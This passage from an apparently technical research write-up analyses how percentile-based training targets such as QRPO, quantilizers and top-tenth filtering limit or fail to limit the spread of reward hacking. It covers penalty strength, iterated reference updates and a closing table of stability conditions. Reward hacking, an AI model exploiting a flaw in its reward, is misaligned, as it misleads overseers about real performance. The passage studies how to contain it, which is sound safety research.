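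QRPO also penalises the model for moving away from the reference, with a strength β. For continuous rewards, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by

e^(rank/β) / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)].

The largest possible rank is 1, so when β is small no answer becomes more than about 1/β times as likely as under the reference policy. With β = 0.1 that is a factor of ten, the same limit as for a quantilizer that picks from the top tenth. Matrenok and colleagues interpret the result as roughly picking the best of 1/β + 1 answers, which is eleven here. If 1 per cent of the reference answers use the exploit, the optimal policy uses it about 10 per cent of the time, however large its return.

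The protection weakens as β gets smaller. When Matrenok and colleagues compared penalty strengths, β = 0.003 gave the best overall reward. At that value, the limit is a factor of about 333, and the hacked share would go from 1 per cent to about 99. Updating the reference also weakens the protection. Many developers train in several rounds and sample new reference answers from the latest model each time, and Matrenok and colleagues say that QRPO would fit easily into this process. With β = 0.1, the hacked share would go from 1 per cent to 10 after the first round, 73 after the second and almost 100 after the third.

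Ranks also discard information. Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 reference answers per prompt, and their best models often needed only one or three. With three, every answer that beats all of them gets the same rank, so an excellent honest kernel gets no more credit than a good one. More reference answers would separate the two kernels but take more computation, and few of those answers would be in the upper tail.

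QRPO performed well on ordinary tasks. On LeetCode problems, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with QRPO passed 32.7 per cent of tests on average, compared with 30.2 per cent for DPO, a common method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. QRPO also favoured long answers less, but ranks may not be the reason, because another method that used the raw reward scores favoured them less too. These results don't show whether a model spreads an exploit it has found.

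### The missing experiment and the conditions for stability

No published test seems to cover an agent that aims at a percentile of its own returns and then discovers an exploit. The closest studies each lack one part. Shinriki and colleagues set the satisfaction level themselves, and their ideal level lies midway between the true averages of the best and second-best options, which a real agent would not know. SPEAR uses a moving median, but its tests did not measure how a known exploit spreads. *SimHack* measures this spread but has no percentile target. Once its data is released, as planned, a researcher could use it to see how different estimators respond as hacking spreads. Testing how the target and the agent's behavior affect each other would require new training runs, because a different target would have changed what the models did.

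Until then, the conditions below rest mainly on the simple models. They use the 90th percentile and assume that hacks outrank honest work.

| Use of the percentile | When hacking stays limited | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Aim close to X(90), window of 100 | Accidental hacks are at most about 2 per cent | A broken target sustains itself |
| Aim close to the 90th percentile, window of 1,000 | Accidental hacks are at most about 5 per cent | Recovery takes about 900 clean episodes |
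| Aim close to a fixed-step tracker | Accidental hacks stay below 10 per cent in the long run | The target follows real improvement slowly |
| Copy the top tenth | There are no hacks in the record | Any hack that enters the record takes over |
| Copy everything above a fixed threshold | Honest successes are as repeatable as hacks | The target never rises |
| Drop the top 2 per cent, then copy the top tenth | Hacks stay below about 2.2 per cent in a large window | The best honest work is lost |
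| Copy the top tenth, mixed with reference data | More than 90 per cent of the data is from the reference | Learning is slow |
| Subtract a percentile baseline or divide by a percentile range | The exploit earns no more than honest work on average | The percentile itself gives no protection |
| Quantilizer | The reference is fixed, and ε is well above its hacked share | Improvement is limited to what the reference already does |
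| QRPO | The reference is fixed, and β is well above its hacked share | It needs extra samples and blurs differences among the best answers |
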